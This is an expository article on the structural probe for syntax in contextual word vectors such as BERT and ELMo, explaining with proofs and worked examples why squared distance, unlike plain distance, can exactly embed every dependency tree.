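# Why squared distance fits parse trees in contextual word vectors

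## What does the structural probe measure, and what is the puzzle about squaring?

The structural probe is a method for detecting grammatical structure inside a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict words from a large body of text. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced it in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* and tested it on ELMo and BERT, two widely used English models of the time. Such a model represents each word in a sentence as a point in a space of many dimensions. Hewitt and Manning found that, after one simple transformation of this space, the squared distance between two words is surprisingly close to the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The ordinary distance worked less well, and they could not say why.

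### Words as points, sentences as trees

Each position is a list of numbers, or vector. Earlier systems such as word2vec stored one fixed vector for each word, so "store" had the same numbers in a sentence about shops as in one about computer memory. ELMo and BERT instead compute a *contextual word vector*, which depends on the whole sentence, and each of their layers produces a new set of these vectors. A vector has 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, and 1,024 in BERT-large and ELMo. With these numbers as coordinates, an eleven-word sentence at one layer of BERT-large is a set of eleven points in a 1,024-dimensional space.

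Linguists can describe a sentence with a *dependency tree*, a parse tree whose nodes are the sentence's words. An edge links each word to the word it depends on, such as an article to its noun or a subject to its verb. The root, usually the main verb, depends on no other word. The *tree distance* between two words is the number of edges on the path between them.

Hewitt (2019), in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion article to the paper, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Chef" is the subject of "was", so the two are 1 step apart in the parse tree. "Store" is 4 steps from "was", along a path through "to", "ran" and "chef". In the written sentence, however, "store" is next to "was" and "chef" is six places away, so someone who went by adjacency alone would conclude that the store was out of food.

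The tree distances between all pairs of words in a sentence determine the whole tree except the direction of its edges, since linking every pair at distance 1 recovers it. The longer distances follow from the tree and are relevant to grammar. For example, an English verb agrees in number with its subject however many other nouns come between them, and the subject is closer to the verb in the tree than those other nouns are. A model whose word vectors lay at the right distances would therefore hold the sentence's structure in a very usable form.

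### The probe

Nobody would expect the raw vectors to lie at exactly these distances, since a word's vector also has to carry its meaning and much else. Hewitt and Manning therefore allowed one linear transformation first. The *probe matrix* B has k rows and m columns, where m is the length of the word vectors, and multiplying a word vector by B gives a new vector of length k. Such a map can rotate the space, stretch it in some directions and flatten it in others. It cannot bend the space, and the same B has to serve for every word of every sentence. The predicted tree distance between words i and j, with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, is

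‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The probe subtracts one vector from the other, applies B, squares each of the k resulting numbers and adds them up. By Pythagoras' theorem, this sum is the square of the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two mapped points, or *plain distance*. The probe uses the sum without taking its square root.

One can also keep the vectors where they are and treat B as a new way of measuring distance in the original space, through the matrix A = BᵀB. A perfect result would then mean that the model's own space has a built-in measure of syntactic distance, one that holds across all sentences. (Where B flattens a direction completely, two different vectors can end up at distance zero, so the measure is strictly a "pseudometric".)

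The entries of B come from training on sentences with known parse trees. The language model stays fixed throughout. Gradient descent, a procedure that makes many small adjustments in whichever direction reduces the error, changes B alone. With T(i, j) for the true tree distance and nₛ for the number of words in sentence s, the error to minimise is

Σₛ (1/nₛ²) Σᵢⱼ | T(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Suppose the mapped points for "store" and "was" lie at a squared distance of 3.2. Their distance in the tree is 4, so this pair adds 0.8. The inner sum covers all pairs of words, 121 in the chef sentence counting both orders and each word with itself. Dividing by the square of the sentence length keeps long sentences from dominating. This is an L1 loss because it adds up absolute errors without squaring them. The squaring in the puzzle applies to the vector distance, inside the absolute value bars. An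 error of one step adds the same amount to the loss whether the words are neighbours in the tree or ten steps apart, so B has to fit both long and short distances.

Hewitt and Manning score the trained probe in two ways. For the first score, they build the *minimum spanning tree*, which joins all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. One can build it by going through the word pairs from closest to farthest and joining each pair unless that would close a loop. The *undirected unlabelled attachment score*, or UUAS, is the share of true edges that this tree recovers. The chef sentence has ten edges, so a predicted tree with eight of them scores 80%. The score excludes punctuation and does not depend on the direction of an edge or the type of grammatical relation.

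The other score is a Spearman correlation. For each word in a sentence, it measures how well the ranking of the other words by predicted distance agrees with their ranking by true distance, with 1 for perfect agreement. Hewitt and Manning average the result over sentences of the same length and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words. This score takes all the distances into account, while the spanning tree depends mostly on the short ones.

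They train a separate probe for depth, the number of edges between a word and the root, to recover the direction of the edges. Of two linked words, the deeper one depends on the other. The depth probe has its own matrix B, and training fits the squared length of each mapped vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖², to the word's depth, which is 0 for "was", 1 for "chef" and 4 for "store". The probe is scored on the percentage of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the root, and on the Spearman correlation between predicted and true depths.

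### The 2019 experiment

Hewitt and Manning took their sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text parsed by hand, and used the parses in the form of dependency trees. Parsing researchers usually train on sections 02 to 21, tune on section 22 and test on section 23. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), who have re-run the probe on newer models, count 47,332 scorable edges in the test section alone.

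Because B learns from parsed sentences, a high score might reflect what B has picked up in training and owe little to the language model. Hewitt and Manning guarded against this with four baselines, each of which has something useful to a parser but should not be able to parse:

- A left-to-right chain links every word to the next one. It shows how far word order alone will go.
- ELMo's layer 0 gives each word a vector computed from its spelling, with no information about the sentence or the word's place in it. It controls for what the identity of the words gives away.
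- A "decay" baseline replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all the layer-0 vectors in the sentence, with weights that halve for every word of distance. It controls for a crude mixing of neighbours.
- A random network passes the layer-0 vectors through a recurrent layer of the same size as ELMo's, with random weights and no training. It controls for the architecture, since it can mix context in the way ELMo does but has learned nothing about how to do so.

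Hewitt and Manning report these scores:

| Representation | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Decay | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
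| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The chain contains every link between adjacent words and no others, so its 48.9% is the share of true edges that join neighbours. A score of 50% would therefore barely improve on word order alone. The random network scores 59.8%, which shows that a trained B can extract a lot even from an untrained model. But Hewitt and Manning found that the trees behind that score were mostly chains with simple departures from them.

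BERT-large at layer 15 beats the random network by 22.7 points. The cleaner comparison is with ELMo's layer 1, because the random network has the same capacity and lacks only the training. That gap is 17.2 points, and it is the best estimate in the experiment of what learning from text adds. (BERT has a different architecture, so some of its lead could come from there.)

The probe matrices behind these numbers were square. For BERT-large, B had 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or a little over a million adjustable entries, so it could learn some of the tree structure itself instead of only revealing what the word vectors encode. Hewitt and Manning therefore also trained probes with fewer rows, which force all the tree distances into a space of fewer dimensions. Accuracy stopped improving once the number of rows, k, reached 64 or 128. With 64 rows, B has 65,536 entries and discards all but 64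 of the 1,024 dimensions. Accuracy leveled off at about the same k for ELMo and both sizes of BERT, which Hewitt and Manning noted "with curiosity" but did not explain.

Hewitt and Manning expected a deep neural network in place of B to parse more accurately, but they deliberately used a single linear map because it succeeds only if the vectors already contain something close to the tree's distances. A more powerful probe could construct the tree from other clues.

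Vigneaux and colleagues later applied the structural probe to newer models as well as BERT-base. With k = 64, peak UUAS on the treebank's development section was 81.5% for BERT-base, 78.8% for DeBERTa, 78.3% for GPT-J-6B, 77.6% for GPT-2 and 76.2% for ModernBERT. GPT-J-6B is far larger than BERT-base but scored about three points lower. They also added a control that the 2019 paper lacked, a model from the BERT family trained on sentences with their words in random order. It scored 9.3%, well below even the spelling-based vectors of 2019, which makes it hard to believe that B can produce trees from any vectors it is given.

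In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues tested structural probes on controlled sentences. The probes were biased towards words that are close together in the sentence and did poorly on deeply nested structure, but they still found syntactic links far more accurately than either a linear baseline or the models' untransformed vectors. The scores above therefore do reflect syntax, but because they are averages over newspaper sentences, they overstate how well the probe finds long-range links like the one in the chef sentence.

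### Why square the distance?

All of these figures come from squared distances, which seems odd at first glance because plain distance is the more obvious geometric counterpart to tree distance. Tree distance and plain distance both obey the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from one point to another is never longer than going through a third. Squared distance can violate it. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance between the ends is 4, but the squared distances of the two steps through the middle add up to only 2.

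In a footnote, Hewitt and Manning say that the squared version "consistently performs better" for both distances and depths. Hewitt's companion article describes it as "considerably better in practice". Neither gives any figures, such as a UUAS for a probe trained on plain distance or a comparison by model or layer, so a reader cannot tell how large the improvement is. It is also unclear which measure "better" refers to. An appendix to the paper says that squaring mattered for recreating the exact distances and depths, but a probe could miss the exact values and still get most of the trees right.

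The footnote is more than a minor matter of tuning because, as noted in the same appendix, neither of the two distance scores is sensitive to squaring. Replacing each distance that a trained probe predicts with its square root changes the numbers but not their order. The minimum spanning tree and the Spearman correlation depend only on that order, so distance and squared distance give the same tree and the same scores.

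Any advantage in those scores must therefore arise during the training of B. Training on squared distance pushes the mapped points for "store" and "was" towards a squared distance of 4, which is a plain distance of 2. Training on plain distance pushes the same two points towards a plain distance of 4. For "chef" and "was", the target is 1 in both cases. Under squared distance, two words sixteen steps apart need only lie four times as far from each other as two linked words, whereas under plain distance they must lie sixteen times as far. The two targets call for different arrangements of points, so gradient descent arrives at a different matrix for each. The puzzle is why word vectors fit the squared-distance arrangement better.

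Hewitt and Manning left this question for future work but suggested possible explanations. The cause might be the gradients, which determine how training adjusts B, since squaring changes how much each pair of words contributes to them. Or squared distance might be able to match the exact tree distances more closely, however B is trained. They also allowed that another function of the distance, or a non-Euclidean distance, might work better than the square.

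Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave part of an answer within months, in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. They proved that every tree can be placed exactly in Euclidean space under squared distance, which is not true of plain distance. This theorem about trees holds whether or not any language model uses it. It may not explain why Hewitt and Manning saw better performance with squared distance, because the gradients could produce the same preference.

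The puzzle about squaring is part of a larger question about what the probe's success shows. Hewitt cautioned from the start that a probe can establish that a model encodes something in a form the probe can extract, but not what the model has learned. This limitation remains. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025), which Manning co-wrote, applied the squared-distance probe to 32 openly available models and compared its scores with how often each model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Across the full set of grammar tests, a model's probe score did not predict its accuracy.

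## Why does squared distance fit every tree when plain distance fits only chains?

Tree distances add up along a path. "Store" is 4 steps from "was", and "was" is 3 steps from "food", so "store" is 7 steps from "food". Points that match a parse tree exactly must have distances that add up the same way. Plain distances do this only when the points lie on a straight line, so they can't fit a tree that branches. Squared distances add up when the segments between points meet at a right angle, and a space with many dimensions has room for many right angles.

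### Plain distance fails at the first branch

The smallest tree that branches is a *star* with three leaves, which is a central node linked to three others. In the chef sentence, "chef" is the center of such a star, linked to "The", "ran" and "was". Each of these three words is 1 step from "chef" and 2 steps from the other two.

Suppose four points lay at exactly these plain distances. The path from "The" to "ran" through "chef" would have length 1 + 1 = 2, the same as the direct distance. In Euclidean space, passing through a third point adds no length only if that point is on the straight line between the two ends, so "chef" would have to be the midpoint between "The" and "ran". By the same argument, it would also have to be the midpoint between "The" and "was". But the straight line from "The" through "chef" reaches only one point at distance 2 from "The", so "ran" and "was" would both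 have to be that point, although they should be 2 apart. Coenen and colleagues use this argument to show that the star has no exact placement in any number of dimensions.

*Embeddings of finite metric spaces in Hilbert space* (2013), a post on a Princeton University blog, has an even shorter proof. The three leaves would lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the centre, and two points on it are 2 apart only if they are at opposite ends of a diameter. Three points cannot all be opposite one another. If the leaves stay at distance 1 from the centre, spreading them at angles of 120 degrees comes closest, with each pair about 1.73 apart.

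Any tree with a node that has three or more links contains this star, so plain distance cannot fit it. The remaining trees are unbranched chains, which fit because their nodes can be spaced evenly along a line. "Dogs chase cats" is a chain with "chase" in the middle, but "Mary gave John flowers" does not fit because "gave" has three links. A probe trained on plain distance therefore has an exact solution only for the simplest sentences.

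The impossibility proof alone does not show that a plain-distance probe must perform badly, because the probe could still find a good approximation. The same post cites Bourgain's 1985 theorem that any table of distances between n points fits into Euclidean space with a distortion that grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Distortion measures how unevenly a placement stretches the distances. It may be lower for particular kinds of table.

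The same obstacle arises beyond Euclidean distance. In *Some Results on Metric Trees*, Aksoy and Oikhberg (2010) point out that the three-leaf star does not fit into any *strictly convex* space, where the straight line is the only shortest route between two points. They also show that every tree fits exactly under city-block distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate. Under this distance, two points often have several equally short routes between them, so two branches can both continue a shortest route without overlapping.

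### How every tree fits under squared distance

Coenen and colleagues call a placement of a tree's nodes a *Pythagorean embedding* if the squared distance between two points equals the tree distance for every pair of nodes. They prove that every tree with n nodes has such an embedding in n − 1 dimensions. Their proof is a recipe for building one:

1. Put the root at the origin.
2. Give each edge its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to the vectors of all the other edges. A tree with n nodes has n − 1 edges, so n − 1 dimensions are enough.
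3. Put every other node at its parent's position plus the vector of the edge between them.

The position of a node is then the sum of the edge vectors on its path from the root. When one node's position is subtracted from another's, the edges their paths from the root share cancel out. This leaves one vector, with a plus or minus sign, for each edge on the path between the two nodes. If that path has m edges, the difference is the sum of m perpendicular vectors of length 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared length is m, which is the tree distance.

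The right angles matter because of how lengths combine. For any two steps a and b,

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2a·b

The last term contains the dot product a·b, which is zero when the steps are perpendicular, positive when the angle between them is less than 90°, and negative when it is greater. Squared lengths therefore add up if and only if the steps are perpendicular. For plain lengths, the condition is that b points in the same direction as a.

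Now consider a path that reaches a node with two edges leading onward. Under plain distance, both edges have to continue in the direction of arrival, so two onward steps of the same length end at the same point. Under squared distance, each has to turn at a right angle to the direction of arrival and to the other edge. Every new edge can do this by taking up a new dimension, however many edges meet at the node. (Directions chosen at random in a high-dimensional space are also close to perpendicular, so an approximate version is easy to produce.)

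### The chef sentence in ten dimensions

"The chef who ran to the store was out of food" has 11 words and 10 edges, so its Pythagorean embedding has 10 dimensions. Every word except the root, "was", has one edge to the word it depends on, so we can name each edge after its dependent word. The ten coordinates in the table stand for the edges of "The", "chef", "who", "ran", "to", "the", "store", "out", "of" and "food", in that order.

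| Word | Depends on | Position | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | chef | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| chef | was | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| who | ran | (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| ran | chef | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| to | ran | (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| the | store | (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 |
| store | to | (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
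| was | (root) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| out | was | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| of | out | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| food | of | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | 3 |

A word has a 1 for its own edge and for each edge above it on the way to the root. "Store", for instance, has a 1 for "store", "to", "ran" and "chef". Subtracting the position of "food" from that of "store" gives

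(0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, −1, −1, −1)

Seven of these entries are 1 or −1, so the squared distance is 7. The path in the tree is store–to–ran–chef–was–out–of–food, which also has 7 edges. For "who" and "store", the edges of "ran" and "chef" cancel, so the squared distance is 3, matching the 3 edges of the path who–ran–to–store.

The last column shows that the squared length of a word's vector is the word's depth in the tree. This follows because the root is at the origin, so a vector's squared length is its squared distance from the root. Hewitt and Manning trained separate matrices for distances and depths, but in the ideal arrangement a single linear map could give both.

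Depth is harder to fit than distance, however. Moving all the points of a sentence by the same vector changes their lengths but not the distances between them. If "food" were at the origin, squared length would count the steps from "food". The shared matrix B cannot shift each sentence into place, so for squared length to match depth, it would have to send the root of every sentence to the origin, whichever word that was. Hewitt and Manning's scores do not show whether one matrix can do this.

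The same table also works for city-block distance, because each coordinate of the difference between two points is 0, 1 or −1, so its square equals its absolute value. Google's PAIR group (People + AI Research), which published a companion note to the theorem, adds that this agreement depends on the edges lining up with the axes. Rotating the points so that the edge of "chef" runs diagonally between two axes raises its city-block length from 1 to 1.41 but leaves its squared length at 1. Squared distance therefore matches the tree however the points are rotated.

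### Only one shape is possible

The recipe leaves some choices open, such as which word goes at the origin and which direction each edge takes, but none of them affects the shape. Layer and Rhodes (2016), in *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings*, prove that starting from a different node only shifts the points and reflects some of the coordinates. More generally, any two Pythagorean embeddings of the same tree differ by at most a rotation, a reflection and a shift, because the distances between corresponding points are the same.

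The right angles are therefore unavoidable, even between edges that do not touch. Any two edges of a tree lie on a common path. If that path passes through the ends of the first edge, a and b, and then through the ends of the second, c and d, the dot product of the two edge vectors works out as

½ [T(a, d) + T(b, c) − T(a, c) − T(b, d)]

where T is the tree distance. For the edge from "ran" to "chef" and the edge from "out" to "of", this is ½ (4 + 2 − 3 − 3) = 0. The answer is always zero, since the two positive terms and the two negative terms count the same steps. Anyone who finds word vectors at exactly the right squared distances therefore knows the complete shape of the sentence, down to angles that no one measured. This gives researchers a definite ideal with which to compare a model's actual vectors.

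In the ideal shown in the table, every coordinate is 0 or 1, so the words all lie at corners of a *hypercube*, the equivalent of a cube in more than three dimensions. A ten-dimensional hypercube has 1,024 corners, and the chef sentence occupies 11 of them. Trees with four nodes fit on an ordinary cube. A three-leaf star takes up one corner and its three neighbours, and a four-node chain runs along three edges to the opposite corner. Under squared distance, then, even a chain turns a right angle at every node between its ends instead of lying on a straight line.

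Layer and Rhodes also give a rule for the angles. The dot product of the vectors from one word to two others equals the number of edges shared by the paths to those two words. From "was", the paths to "store" and "food" share no edges, so the angle is a right angle. From "store", the paths to "was" and "food" share four edges, so the angle is acute. The number of shared edges cannot be negative, so no three words form an obtuse angle.

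Tree distance always obeys the triangle inequality, but squared distance can violate it. By the formula for ‖a + b‖², this happens exactly when the angle at the intermediate point is obtuse. The extreme case is three points on a straight line, where the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. The points of a Pythagorean embedding never form an obtuse angle, so squared distance between them obeys the inequality, as it must to match tree distance. Squared distance can still violate the inequality for other points in the same space, including the mapped vectors of a real sentence, which only approximate a Pythagorean embedding.

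The angles also reflect how words group into phrases. Cutting the edge between "chef" and "was" divides the tree into "The chef who ran to the store" and "was out of food". In the table, words in the subject differ from one another only in the coordinates of "The", "who", "ran", "to", "the" and "store", and words in the rest of the sentence only in those of "out", "of" and "food". Any step between two words in the subject is therefore perpendicular to any step between two words in the other part. Layer and Rhodes prove that the same holds wherever one cuts a tree.

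Placing every edge at right angles to the others takes many dimensions. Layer and Rhodes show that a tree of n nodes needs exactly n − 1 under squared distance, because each added node brings an edge whose direction cannot be made by combining the existing ones. Plain distance can place a chain of any length in one dimension, but squared distance needs ten for a chain of 11 words, as it does for any other tree of that size. The models have enough dimensions for this. Even a probe matrix with 64 rows, about the size at which Hewitt and Manning's accuracy leveled off, could hold an exact placement of a sentence of up to 65 words. But fewer dimensions are enough to approximate the distances, so this count does not explain why accuracy leveled off where it did.

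The edges also don't have to be equally long. If an edge of length w gets a vector of length √w, squared distances still add up to the total length of the path. For example, if the edge between "The" and "chef" has length 0.5 and the edge between "chef" and "was" has length 1.5, the edge vectors have lengths of about 0.71 and 1.22, and the squared distance between "The" and "was" is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The hypercube becomes a box with unequal sides, but all the right angles remain. A language model could therefore place words joined by some kinds of grammatical links closer together than words joined by others and still represent the tree exactly, as a tree with weighted edges.

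### A theorem found several times

Coenen and colleagues did not claim to be first. They credit Maehara (2013), in *Euclidean embeddings of finite metric spaces*, with an independent version of the theorem, and the mathematics behind it goes back to Isaac Schoenberg in the 1930s. Schoenberg found a test for whether a table of distances fits into Euclidean space, which Faver, Kochalski and colleagues (2012), in *Roundness properties of ultrametric spaces*, state in terms of a matrix. One picks a base point 0 and calculates, for each pair of remaining points j and k,

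aⱼₖ = ½ [d(0, j)² + d(0, k)² − d(j, k)²]

This is the dot product that points j and k would need if the base point were at the origin. The distances fit if and only if the matrix of these numbers is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that the sum of aⱼₖxⱼxₖ over all j and k is never negative, whatever the numbers x. The sum can't be negative because it would be the squared length of a combination of the points. The rank of the matrix (the number of independent rows) is the number of dimensions needed.

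With the centre as the base point, the test shows that the three-leaf star fits squared distance but not plain distance. For plain distance, the leaves are 1 from the centre and 2 from one another, so the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and ½ (1 + 1 − 4) = −1 everywhere else. With each x equal to 1, the nine entries add up to 3 − 6 = −3, so the matrix fails the test. For squared distance to equal tree distance, the plain distance between two leaves has to be √2. The entries off the diagonal are then ½ (1 + 1 − 2) = 0, and the matrix passes the test with rank 3. For a larger tree with the root as base point, aⱼₖ is the number of edges shared by the paths from the root to j and k.

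Specialists had long taken the theorem for granted by the time language models appeared. In *Comparing the generalized roundness of metric spaces*, Levy-Moore, Nichols and Weston (2016) describe an equivalent statement about trees as folklore and point to a proof by Kelly. They also credit Hjorth and colleagues with a stronger result for finite trees, from which the n − 1 dimensions follow.

Biologists found the same result separately. In a *phylogenetic tree*, which shows how species descend from common ancestors, the leaves are the species and the lengths of the edges measure evolutionary change. De Vienne and colleagues noticed in 2011 that the square roots of the distances in such a tree fit into Euclidean space, which made it easier to apply standard statistical methods to them. They based their argument on a model of a trait that changes at random along the branches. Layer and Rhodes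 found that this argument equated two matrices that cannot be equal, since only one depends on the position of the root. They gave a direct proof, using essentially the same construction as Coenen and colleagues did three years later. Biologists usually have data only for the leaves, but every node of a dependency tree is a word with its own vector, so a researcher can look for all the edges of the ideal shape in a language model.

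### Graphs that do not fit

The theorem would be less interesting if squared distance could accommodate any network of links. It cannot, and a condition called *negative type* separates the cases that fit from those that do not. To apply it to a table of distances d, one gives each point i a weight ηᵢ, positive or negative, so that the weights add up to zero. The table has negative type if

Σᵢⱼ d(i, j) ηᵢ ηⱼ ≤ 0

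for every such choice of weights, where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of points. This is Schoenberg's test without the need for a base point. The square roots of the distances fit into Euclidean space exactly when the table has negative type.

The condition is necessary. If the distances in the table are squared distances between points with positions pᵢ, multiplying out the squares turns the sum into −2‖Σᵢ ηᵢpᵢ‖², which cannot be positive.

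For a tree, we can check the condition edge by edge. An edge adds 1 to the distance between two nodes if it lies on the path between them, and 0 otherwise. Cutting the edge splits the tree into two parts. If the weights in one part add up to S, those in the other add up to −S, so the edge contributes 2 × S × (−S) = −2S² to the sum. No edge contributes a positive amount, so every tree has negative type. This is a second proof that every tree has a Pythagorean embedding.

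The sum for a tree is also strictly negative unless all the weights are zero. It can be zero only if S is zero for every edge. For the edge to a leaf, this means the leaf's weight is zero, and one can then remove the leaf and repeat the argument until no nodes are left. Faver and colleagues prove that this strict form of the condition holds exactly when the points need the full n − 1 dimensions.

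The argument requires that only one path connect any two nodes. In a graph with loops, cutting a single edge may leave the graph connected, so the proof no longer applies. Some of these graphs still fit. For example, a loop of four nodes fits on the corners of a square with sides of length 1, where opposite corners are two edges apart and have a squared distance of 2.

One more node is enough to make the fit impossible. In the graph K(2,3), two nodes each have links to the same three others, and there are no other links. Counting steps along the shortest path, the two nodes are 2 apart, the three others are 2 apart from one another, and every node in the group of two is 1 step from every node in the group of three. Give each of the two nodes a weight of 3 and each of the three a weight of −2, so that the weights add up to zero. The sum is then

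| Pairs | Ordered pairs | Distance | Product of weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the group of two | 2 | 2 | 9 | 36 |
| Within the group of three | 6 | 2 | 4 | 48 |
| Between the groups | 12 | 1 | −6 | −72 |
| Total | | | | 12 |

The total is positive, so K(2,3) does not have negative type, and no arrangement of five points in any number of dimensions has these squared distances.

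The geometric reason is the same as for the star under plain distance. Call the two nodes A and A′. Their plain distance would have to be √2, and each of the three other nodes would be at distance 1 from both. Since 1² + 1² = (√2)², the lines from each of these three nodes to A and A′ would meet at a right angle, so all three nodes would lie on the sphere whose diameter is the segment from A to A′. But the three nodes would also have to be √2 apart, which is the sphere's full diameter, and three points on a sphere can't all be opposite one another.

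Any table of distances fits if the distances are compressed enough. Deza and Maehara (1990), in *Metric transforms and Euclidean embeddings*, prove that raising all the distances between n points to a power of at most 0.72/n always makes them Euclidean. For six points, they find that the largest power that works for every table is about 0.29, well below the 0.5 of a square root. The guaranteed power shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows, but the square root works for trees of any size.

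Hewitt and Manning suggest using the probe to look for other kinds of graph structure in language models. Some linguistic analyses let a word depend on several others, which can create loops. When a graph has loops, there may be no way to place the words so that their squared distances exactly match the distances in the graph. The probe could therefore score low on such a graph because of the geometry of squared distance, even if the model encodes every link.

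## Is two the only exponent that works?

Coenen and colleagues call a placement of a tree's nodes a *power-p embedding* if the Euclidean distance between every two nodes, raised to the power p, equals their tree distance. Plain distance is the case p = 1 and squared distance is p = 2, but p could also be 1.5 or 3. Hewitt and Manning had acknowledged that some function other than the square might work better.

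If the exponent is p, two nodes that are m steps apart in the tree must lie m^(1/p) apart in space. For two steps, that distance is 2 when p = 1, about 1.59 when p = 1.5, and about 1.41 when p = 2. Exponents below 1 fail because the two ends of a three-node chain would have to be more than 2 apart while each was 1 from the middle, which violates the triangle inequality.

### How far apart the leaves of a star can be

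Stars give the clearest limit on p. Put the centre of a star with k leaves at the origin. The leaves are then vectors v₁ to vₖ of length 1, and every two of them must be 2^(1/p) apart. The sum of the vectors has a squared length that cannot be negative:

0 ≤ ‖v₁ + … + vₖ‖² = k + Σᵢ≠ⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ

The last sum has k(k − 1) terms, so the average dot product is at least −1/(k − 1), and some pair of leaves has a dot product at least that large. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2vᵢ·vⱼ, so for that pair it is at most 2 + 2/(k − 1) = 2k/(k − 1).

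So however one arranges the leaves, some pair is at most √(2k/(k − 1)) apart. This limit falls towards √2 as k grows. For any p below 2, the required distance 2^(1/p) is greater than √2, so a star with enough leaves has no power-p embedding. For p = 1.9, 28 leaves are enough. Coenen and colleagues use this argument to prove that no exponent below 2 works for every tree.

The same calculation gives the smallest exponent for each star. Leaves that spread out evenly, like the corners of a triangle or a tetrahedron around its centre, reach the limit exactly. The star therefore fits if 2^(1/p) is at most √(2k/(k − 1)). Squaring both sides and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

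p ≥ 2 / (1 + log₂(k/(k − 1)))

| Leaves | Greatest distance the leaves can all keep | Smallest exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.74 |
| 20 | 1.45 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 1.97 |

A star with two leaves is a chain, so plain distance works. Three leaves can be placed in a plane, each at distance 1 from the center and 120 degrees apart. This embedding is exact for p = 1.26, since the leaves are 1.73 apart and 1.73 raised to the power 1.26 is 2, their distance in the tree.

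### Once an exponent works, every larger one does

Coenen and colleagues also cite Schoenberg's 1937 result that a table of distances with a power-p embedding has a power-q embedding for every q greater than p. This holds because Euclidean distances remain Euclidean when all are raised to the same power between 0 and 1, although the new arrangement may need more dimensions.

One proof takes the squared distances D and a power a between 0 and 1, and writes Dᵃ as an integral over positive λ of terms 1 − e^(−λD) with positive coefficients. In the test for negative type, the weights on the points add up to zero, so the 1s cancel. The Gaussian terms e^(−λD) never give a negative total, so −e^(−λD) never gives a positive one, and the table of Dᵃ passes the test.

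Every tree therefore has a smallest exponent that fits it, and all larger exponents fit it too. Since 2 works for all trees, so do 3 and 10. Larger exponents also fit some graphs that squared distance cannot. *On the supremal p-negative type of a finite metric space* (Sánchez, 2011) gives a formula that yields a smallest exponent of 2.57 for K(2,3), the five-node graph with loops that has no exact placement under squared distance. Someone adapting the probe to graphs with loops might therefore have reason to try exponents above 2.

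### No single sentence needs an exponent of 2

Every finite tree also has an exact embedding for some exponent below 2, so the star argument does not show that a parse tree needs squared distance.

The proof uses negative type. A power-p embedding exists exactly when the tree distances, each raised to the power 2/p, have negative type. For p = 2 this power is 1, so the distances don't change. For p slightly below 2, the distances must still have negative type when raised to a power slightly above 1.

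Hjorth and colleagues proved that finite trees pass the strict form of the test at power 1. Doust and Weston (2007), in *Enhanced negative type for finite metric trees*, calculated how far below zero the sum must be. Suppose the weights are scaled so that the positive ones add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1. Each edge still contributes −2S², where S is the total weight on one side of it. The positive and negative weights sit on different nodes, so all the positive weight has to cross at least one edge to cancel the negative weight. The sizes of S over all edges therefore add up to at least 1. The sum of their squares is smallest when S has the same size on all n − 1 edges, so the whole sum is at most −2/(n − 1).

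Every tree has a choice of weights that reaches this value, so the margin depends only on the number of edges, not on the tree's shape. Doust and Weston compare this to building trees from a box of matches, where every tree that uses all the matches has the same margin. For the chef sentence, whose tree has ten edges, the sum is never above −0.2.

A small enough change in the power changes the sum by less than this margin, so the table still passes. Li and Weston (2009) prove more generally, in *Strict p-negative type of a metric space*, that if a finite table of distances passes the strict test at some power, it also passes at some higher power. They also prove that a finite table passes the strict test at every power below the highest one that works, but fails it at that highest power.

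A tree with n nodes fits into fewer than n − 1 dimensions at the smallest exponent that works for it, but needs all n − 1 at any larger exponent. The three-leaf star is flat at p = 1.26. At any larger p, its leaves move closer together, like the ribs of a closing umbrella, and it needs a third dimension.

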